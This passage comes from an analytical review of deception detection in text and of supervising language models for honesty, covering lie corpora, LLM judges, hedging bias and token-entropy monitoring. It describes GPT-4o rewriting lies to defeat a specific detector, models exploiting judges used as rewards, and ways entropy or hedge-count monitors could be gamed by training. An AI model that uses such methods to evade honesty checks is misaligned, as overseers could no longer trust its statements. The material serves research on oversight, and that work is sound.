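Classifiers showed the same contrast. A fine-tuned language model reached an F1 score of nearly 0.8 on the opinions, but every kind of model stayed close to chance on the new collections.

The new collections may not be a fair test of lying, though. Participants were openly told to argue for a position, even against their own beliefs, and were offered a bonus for being convincing. That resembles a debating exercise, in which few people would feel guilty or worry about being caught. Velutharambath and colleagues themselves suggest that a liar and a debater may write alike. The result is therefore stronger evidence about one-sided arguments than about alibis or insurance claims.

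### Lies that are mostly true

Loconte and Kleinberg studied accounts that mix truth with lies, as a dishonest insurance claim might. They asked 1,042 people for an honest account of an event from the past two years, such as a car accident, a job interview or a break-up. Each person also wrote a version with lies that would bring some advantage, and then marked the lies. On average, the lies accounted for 32% of the words in the dishonest versions.

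About 36% of the lies were based on something the writer had experienced. This is a problem for reality monitoring, because these lies can include real sights, sounds and names from a different occasion.

The best of several classifiers, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, got 64% of the 2,084 accounts right, where guessing would get 50%. A classifier that used LIWC categories got 58%, as did one that used 26 measures based on theories of deception. An earlier model had reached 79% on other collections, where most of the lies were complete inventions or false opinions. It got 56% on the 2,084 accounts, because it classified 76% of the honest ones correctly but 35% of the dishonest ones.

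An accuracy of 64% would cause serious problems in practice. The Llama model correctly classified 73% of dishonest accounts and 55% of honest ones. If an insurer applied it to 1,000 claims, 100 of which contained lies, and it performed at the same rates, it would flag 73 dishonest claims and 405 honest ones. About 85% of the flagged claims would be honest.

Of the 26 theory-based measures, only the numbers of words and syllables differed significantly across the whole set. Both were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the dishonest accounts. The counts of people, places, times and quantities did not differ significantly, contrary to the prediction of the verifiability approach.

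Larger differences appeared within single events, but their direction depended on the lie's purpose. The table gives these differences, measured in standard deviations, with a dash where the result was not significant.

| Event and purpose of the lie | Positive tone | Words for space, time and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Job interview: exaggerate past experience | 0.52 higher in lies | 0.44 lower in lies |
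| Hospital stay: exaggerate side effects | 0.49 lower in lies | – |
| Car accident: claim more damage | 0.61 lower in lies | 0.55 higher in lies |
| Speeding fine: pretend someone else was driving | – | 0.80 higher in lies |

People who wanted a job made their story sound better, and people who wanted compensation made theirs sound worse. A researcher who had studied only the hospital stays might have concluded that liars sound negative, although the job interviews showed the opposite.

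Loconte and Kleinberg also found 16 LIWC categories that differed between honest and dishonest accounts across the whole set, none by more than 0.26 standard deviations, but the published directions seem to be reversed. Honest accounts are listed as longer, although they averaged 132 words and the dishonest ones 145. "He" and "she" are listed as rarer when people were pretending that someone else had been driving, which should have made these words more common. The conclusion that honest accounts contain more social words is therefore probably backwards.

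### Where apparent cues come from

The way researchers collect lies can produce a cue, as it can with hotel reviews. Some researchers take reviews from real customers and pay other people to write fakes. The customers have stayed at the hotel and the paid writers haven't, so a difference in names or sensory details may only reflect who has been there. An unhappy guest who exaggerates could still mention the right street and the receptionist's name.

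Opinion essays have a similar problem. A person who supports abortion rights has probably thought about the arguments for that side and may have personal reasons for the view, but has less to draw on when defending the opposite view. Honest opinions in the table were longer and had more self-references, which may reflect familiarity as much as sincerity. These differences disappeared when people argued about camels, a subject on which few have personal experience to draw on for either side. Familiarity would explain this, although the two collections also differ in other ways, such as the instruction to be persuasive.

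A writer's background can also make honest text look dishonest. Velutharambath and colleagues describe earlier research in which people using a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts, which resemble lies even when they are true. In other studies they cite, liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less often, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more. A cue that works among American students might therefore make an honest immigrant look like a liar.

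### Judging detail alone

Some evidence is more favourable to verbal cues. In a series of studies published in 2023, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues had people rate only how detailed a statement was, then inferred honesty from the ratings. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) reports that this method was right 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% when people judged honesty directly.

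The improvement suggests that detail can help people detect lies, and that they normally judge less accurately because they also rely on bad cues. It doesn't show that counting names would work as well, because a person can recognize a vivid description that contains no names or numbers.

The method did less well when Kleinberg and colleagues applied it to new material, 243 true and 262 invented stories about personal events from the past six months. For the invented stories, other people wrote about a real event from a short summary, as if they had been there. Direct judgments of honesty could not separate the true stories from the invented ones. Ratings of detail did, but only by 0.30 standard deviations (an AUC of 0.58), compared with 0.97 in one of the original studies.

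The change in setting probably explains part of the drop. The original studies concerned recent activities on a university campus, and some used interview techniques meant to bring out detail. The later stories were collected without an interview. The people telling true stories had also had time to forget, while those inventing stories had a summary of something that really happened.

### Rewriting lies for a particular judge

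Kleinberg and colleagues then tested whether lies could still be detected after a language model had rewritten them. In their first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the invented stories in two ways, and the true ones stayed as written. Nearly 1,000 people each rated ten stories for either honesty or detail. Two classifiers also judged the stories, one a fine-tuned language model and the other using only the frequencies of 321 words and short phrases.

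The rewriting made it harder for people to find the lies. Ratings of detail no longer showed a statistically significant difference between true and invented stories. After one kind of rewriting, people who judged honesty directly rated the invented stories 0.25 standard deviations more truthful than the true ones. Rewriting affected the classifiers less. The language model's accuracy fell from 78% to 71% with one kind of rewriting and to 77% with the other, while the word-based classifier stayed at 64% or 65%.

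It would be easy to conclude that the word-based classifier was robust, but the rewriting hadn't been aimed at it. In the second experiment, GPT-4o produced one version of each lie for human readers and another for the word-based classifier. In each case it had some information about how that judge worked. A new group of 302 people rated the stories for detail, and the classifier judged both versions:

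| Judge | Original lies | Rewritten for readers | Rewritten for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: gap in rated detail between true and invented stories | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Word-based classifier: accuracy | 64% | 63% | 51% |

The results for the original lies come from the first experiment. Each judge fell to chance on the version rewritten to fool it and did about as well as before on the other. Across both experiments, the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 63% and 77% when the rewriting wasn't aimed at them. The abstract gives the upper figure as 78%, which is the accuracy on the original stories.

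The rewriting kept most of the content. Another 244 people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically each story followed from its summary. The original lies averaged 3.89, and the two rewritten versions averaged 3.83 and 3.85. The rewriting changed how well the wording matched the cue, but the stories were still lies. This is an adversarial Goodhart effect, like the one in company reports after the finance word lists were published.

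The attack was also fairly weak, because the model rewrote each story once and couldn't see the verdict and try again. But nobody had warned the readers that some stories might have been altered, and a warning could have made them more careful.

Rewriting for human readers also made invented stories easier to identify by length. They were already shorter than true ones, and the gap grew from 0.37 to 0.83 standard deviations. If lengths were normally distributed, length alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.72, better than either judge did. The exact gap is uncertain because the true stories averaged 311 words in the first experiment and 360 in the second, although nobody had rewritten them. In any case, a liar who knew that length mattered could make the story longer.

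Detecting AI writing would not solve the problem either. It might have worked in this experiment, where only the invented stories had been rewritten, but honest people also use language models to improve their writing, and a detector would flag their text too.

The verifiability approach may be harder to defeat. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that it still works after researchers explain it to liars. Truth-tellers respond by adding checkable details, while liars risk exposure if they do the same. But liars face that risk only if somebody might check. If a program only counts names and dates, a liar can invent a lunch with Paul and score as well as someone who really had one.

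### Models can be wrong without lying

A language model can give a false answer without lying. A model that repeats an error from its training data isn't deceiving anyone, so there is no reason to expect its answer to show signs of deception. A deception lexicon would therefore be a poor way to find a model's factual errors, even if it worked perfectly on human lies.

Models can also state things that contradict what they otherwise treat as true, as the MASK benchmark showed. But most of the reasons for expecting cues in human lies don't clearly apply to models. Reality monitoring compares memories of real events with imagined ones, and a chatbot that describes its lunch has no memory of a real one. There is also little reason to assume that it feels guilt or fears exposure. How often it uses "I" may depend mostly on the style it learned in post-training. A model's honest and dishonest statements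 might still differ in wording in some other way, but researchers would have to look for that difference in text from models, and it could change with the next round of training.

The experimental designs are more useful than the word lists for telling honest text from lies. Once researchers know what a model treats as true, they can compare its honest and dishonest statements on the same subject under similar instructions. They also need to test any cue on other subjects, because a classifier can do well on opinions about abortion and fail on facts about camels. If developers used the cue as a reward, they would have to test it again, since training could teach a model to change its wording while still lying.

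Language models aren't necessarily good judges of honesty either. Velutharambath and colleagues asked several models whether writers were lying, and told them to judge intention, not accuracy. GPT-4o mini flagged 12% of the dishonest English arguments and 13% of the honest ones, so its verdicts were no help in telling them apart. Larger models such as GPT-4o did not do much better.

Mistral 7B's explanations for its mistakes suggest a reason. One author who believed that camels store water in their humps had argued, dishonestly, that the humps contain fat. The model classified the argument as truthful because the author was "providing correct information". All these models are old, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. But a developer who used a judge like this to reward honesty would in practice reward statements that sound correct to the judge. A model could then earn the reward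 by stating something it doesn't believe, or lose it by sincerely reporting a mistaken belief.

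## Which measures hold up better than word counts?

A language model can use context that a word list ignores, which probably helped Pei and Jurgens's trained model predict readers' ratings of certainty. Modern language models can score text for almost any quality without special training, but the scores depend heavily on the model.

### Seven judges of the same text

*Same Text, Different Numbers* had seven inexpensive models from different developers score 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which analysts question a company's managers. All seven received the same transcripts, definitions and scales for 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and specificity. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52 and was highest for sentiment, at 0.85.

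The lowest agreement, 0.23, was on the most mechanical measure. The models had to count Hope and colleagues' seven types of specific item and divide by the number of words. OpenAI's model typically counted 12 items per call, and Google's counted 100. The models' word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. According to its output, DeepSeek's model divided the number of characters by 4.5. Using the true word counts raised the agreement to 0.47, so it is better to have a program do the arithmetic even when a model identifies the items.

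Averaging the seven models' scores gives reliable rankings of texts, but the scores themselves are less reliable. For uncertainty, the average had a reliability of 0.90 for ranking calls and 0.65 for absolute scores, where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that about a fifth of the variation in uncertainty scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, and about 60% came from some models consistently giving higher scores than others. Two studies that use different models as judges therefore can't safely compare their average uncertainty scores.

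The models' own confidence didn't show which scores to trust. When both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual, their agreement fell slightly, to 0.48. Two models could also mention the same passage but interpret it differently. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model and Alibaba's Qwen both mentioned the tariffs, but OpenAI's model gave a political-risk score of 0.75 and Qwen gave 0.

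Newer models agree with each other more. On 250 of the calls, the correlation between September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google was 0.61 on the counting task, up from 0.37 for their predecessors, and both came closer to a program's direct count. Agreement on how clearly managers answered rose only from 0.68 to 0.73.

Some differences between judges come from their instructions. The prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) tells the judge to count opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty as hedging. Yeh and colleagues instead ask how confident a sentence sounds, and tell the judge to give a high score to a firm statement that there isn't enough information. A judge would probably rate "The evidence cannot settle this" as hedged under the first prompt and as highly confident under the second.

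### Do judges penalize hedges?

Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested for one such bias by adding hedges or boosters to answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. The judges had a reference answer and had to judge only whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form, but 73.7% with hedges. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, however, accepted slightly more of the answers when they were hedged. On a sample of 100 answers, human judges were about equally accurate with and without hedges (87.0% and 87.3%).

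Those models are old, and later ones seem less affected by confident wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one sounded more assertive. This reversed 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts but only 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Giving the worse answer references reversed 28.2% and 3.1%, and giving it specific details reversed 45.5% and 1.7%. Even the low figures may overstate the bias, because verdicts can also change by chance. Across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right.

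However, the assertiveness test's example compares a plain statement with one that begins "Undoubtedly", and a judge can ignore boosters like this and still penalize hedges. Fein and colleagues found a large penalty for hedged correct answers in recent reward models, including one from the same series as those that did best in the assertiveness test.

Judges also favour confident wording when they assess overall quality without a reference answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models that evaluated job interviews gave hedged answers an average score of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found the same preference in newer models in *Style over Substance?*. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, once confidently and once cautiously, with instructions to preserve the content.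 Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the papers, and confident wording had a strong and consistent effect on their reviews.

Most of that effect could be a penalty for heavy hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions had 3.2 boosters, up from 1.9. The penalty also may not always be a bias. A reviewer who reads that a method is "intended to" preserve something may reasonably infer that its inventors are unsure it does. The penalty is much harder to defend when the judge already has the correct answer.

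Cheaper judges could bring back some of the weaknesses of word counts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models in the comparison but were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut their typical accuracy from 99% to 42%. Developers who need millions of verdicts for training have a strong reason to choose these cheaper judges, but a model can learn to exploit any judge whose verdicts are used to reward it, as happened with the weaker judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

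### Can a supervisor who sees only text reward honesty?

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that the problem is relying on text at all. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't.

The first theorem concerns a model whose answer depends only on the question. If honesty means doing the right thing at least 90% of the time, the model would have to report the conclusion with a probability of at least 0.9 and decline with a probability of at least 0.9 for the same question. This is impossible because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

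The proof is correct, but it requires the same model to be honest in both worlds. A real model only has to be honest in the world its training data come from. If the study exists, the model may have read it. The theorem is more relevant to facts the model can't learn from its training data, such as events after training. A search tool also lets the model's answer depend on the world, so Mason and Anand's second theorem covers models that can look things up.

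It concerns a supervisor with a limited budget for checking each answer:

1. The model gives a plausible answer about the study.
2. Checking it would cost more than the budget, whether or not the study exists.
3. The supervisor therefore sees the same question and the same text in both worlds.
4. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so it is the same in both worlds.
5. Training changes the model only through the reward, so it can't teach the model to give this answer in one world and decline in the other.

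Adding more judges can help if a later judge goes back to the original answer or looks something up, but it doesn't help if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on.

Step 2 is the easiest to avoid. A supervisor who can't check every answer can still check a random few thoroughly, and then the average reward differs between the worlds. In the earlier example, a writer earned 3 points per citation, minus 2 for the effort of finding a real source or 0.1 for inventing one. If the supervisor checked 10% of citations, real sources would earn more on average than invented ones, provided that the penalty for each invented citation caught was more than 16 points on top of the lost reward.

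Step 5 considers one answer in isolation, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a model might learn from questions that are easy to check and apply the lesson to those that aren't. Naboulsi's classifier for fake citations suggests that at least some models contain the information they would need to do this.

Equal rewards also needn't favour invention. If the supervisor rewards every uncheckable answer less than "I don't know", the model learns to decline whether or not the study exists. Declining when the study exists fails Mason and Anand's definition of honesty, but the model invents nothing. They point out that supervisors usually prefer a plausible answer, which pushes training towards invention.

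Mason and Anand restrict the result to supervising a model already in use, because people who prepare training data can spend as long as they like on each example. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which applies the result to any training procedure. The argument is best read as a warning about rewarding claims that nobody checks, and most pipelines seem to reward citations without checking them.

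### Token entropy

Mason and Anand's alternative is to record the model's uncertainty as it generates text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy, which Hou and colleagues used to measure the diversity of an answer's sources, can also measure how evenly these probabilities are spread. The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but only 0.08 bits if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01.

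In one study, four small open models were asked 200 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned things such as invented people, fabricated citations and future events. Entropy distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757. Combinations of text features never exceeded 0.70, and length alone reached 0.63.

They then used each signal to choose which of the 800 answers to check, and replaced any fabrication they found with a refusal. The table shows the share of acceptable answers afterwards. Mason and Anand didn't test random checking, so the random-checking row is calculated from the 24.2% of answers that were wrong, assuming that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

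| Answers to check chosen by | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, with a look-up for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Choosing 80 answers to check by entropy turned up about 47 wrong ones, compared with 27 by length and 19 by chance. Entropy is clearly better than chance, but its lead over length is only 20 answers out of 800, and those 800 answers come from 200 questions. The comparison also favours entropy, because the researchers balanced the test set so that right and wrong answers had similar lengths. They didn't run the budget test with the better combinations of text features.

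On a similar task, Tomani and colleagues' simple hedge count detected unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.75. The models and questions were different, so this doesn't show that hedge counts are as good as entropy, but it makes the gap between 0.70 and 0.757 look less important.

Even in Mason and Anand's study, the confidence that models stated when asked was informative, because it was higher for fabrications, with AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36. A supervisor who knew this could reverse the scores and get AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72. But confidence rose with accuracy in other studies, so the supervisor would need to test the model and the type of question before reversing the scores.

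### Does entropy resist manipulation?

Mason and Anand argue that under standard training a model can't change its entropy without affecting whether it is correct. They leave open whether training that targets entropy could break this link. The argument seems too strong even for standard training. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Doubling the scores that produce these probabilities changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. The entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.89 bits, but the preferred token stays the same. If this happened equally everywhere, entropy might still rank answers well, but it would stop doing so if entropy fell mainly when the model was inventing something.

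This already happens with citations. Mason and Anand found that models wrote fake citations with lower entropy than real ones, probably because a plausible reference is easy to produce in a familiar format. They also note that trained refusals have low entropy, just like confident facts, so entropy becomes a worse signal as models learn to decline. The paper is inconsistent about the general pattern. One passage describes fabrications as low in entropy, while a figure shows high entropy for plausible fabrications and low entropy for familiar facts. An evaluator would first have to find out whether high or low entropy indicates fabrication.

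A reward that includes token probabilities could make them less informative. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests protecting calibration with a penalty equal to the gap between the probability of the model's chosen answer and 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time, assigning a probability of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while assigning 1 gives only 0.30, so this formula rewards false certainty. Squaring the gap fixes this, because the average penalty becomes 0.21 for assigning 0.7 and stays at 0.30 for assigning 1.

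Entropy is also unavailable to many users because developers of the most capable models often don't release token probabilities. Where it was recorded, doing so added only about 2.4% to computing costs.

### Checking claims against sources

Looking up a claim tests grounding directly, and a writer can't pass the test just by changing the wording. The disadvantage is the work involved, which Mason and Anand argue grows faster than the number of claims because a checker also has to compare claims with one another. Ten claims form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. These comparisons matter for a legal argument or a timeline, but much less for a list of separate facts, where each claim needs only its own source.

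Some claims, such as forecasts and statements about private intentions, can't be checked against a source, and failing to find a study doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. The checker can also be wrong. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with database access confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred, but still failed the work because of a false warning attributed to an expert. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning. The problem with Naboulsi's citation judge was that it became stricter partway through the work.

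Spot checks are often enough to estimate an error rate. If 10% of answers are wrong, checking 400 at random gives a margin of error of about 3 points, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million. Spot checks are less suitable for rare faults. If 1% of answers contain a dangerous error, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of finding none. If a single wrong drug dose could harm a patient, somebody has to check every dose.

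### Monitoring a count without rewarding it

Developers can also keep a word count out of the reward and use it only as a warning sign. If the share of answers with a hedge fell from 20% to 8% between two versions of a model, they should check whether the new version is more accurate or just sounds more confident. The count is still crude, but it is more likely to stay as valid as it was because training doesn't directly reward the model for adding "perhaps".

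People's preferences can still affect how many hedges a model uses. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which hedged wording lowered readers' trust, while confident wording raised it even when the answer was wrong. If raters give higher scores to answers they trust, training can remove hedges even if nobody targets them. Correcting the reward model may reduce this effect, but developers would still need to check that the remaining hedges tend to accompany wrong answers.

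The team's own decisions can have the same effect. Suppose it changes the training whenever the alarm goes off and releases the first version that passes. If each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. It is safer to check answers against sources when the alarm goes off, and to judge any fix by those checks instead of by the count.

### Spending 100 checks on 1,000 answers

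Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 answers, 120 of them wrong, and can check only 100, but every check is accurate. The table shows roughly how many wrong answers the evaluator would find with each signal, assuming its scores follow one bell curve among right answers and another among wrong ones. The 0.53 is the average AUC that Tomani and colleagues found for hedge counts, and the other two AUCs are for text features and entropy. Those two were measured on sorting questions, so using them here assumes that they carry over to finding wrong answers.

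| Answers to check chosen by | Wrong answers found | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12 | 108 |
| Signal with an AUC of 0.53 | 14 | 106 |
| Signal with an AUC of 0.70 | 30 | 90 |
| Signal with an AUC of 0.757 | 38 | 82 |

Checking the answers picked out by the best signal finds about three times as many errors as checking at random, but still misses two-thirds of them. It also overstates the error rate, since 38% of the checked answers are wrong, compared with 12% overall. Random checks would give about the right rate on average, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

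A compromise is to choose 80 answers using the best signal and the other 20 at random from the rest. This finds about 34 errors instead of 38, but it lets the evaluator estimate how many errors the signal misses and notice if it stops working. If training reversed the signal, so that wrong answers looked as safe as right ones used to and vice versa, the 800 guided checks over ten such batches would find only about 12 errors, while the 200 random ones would find about 26.
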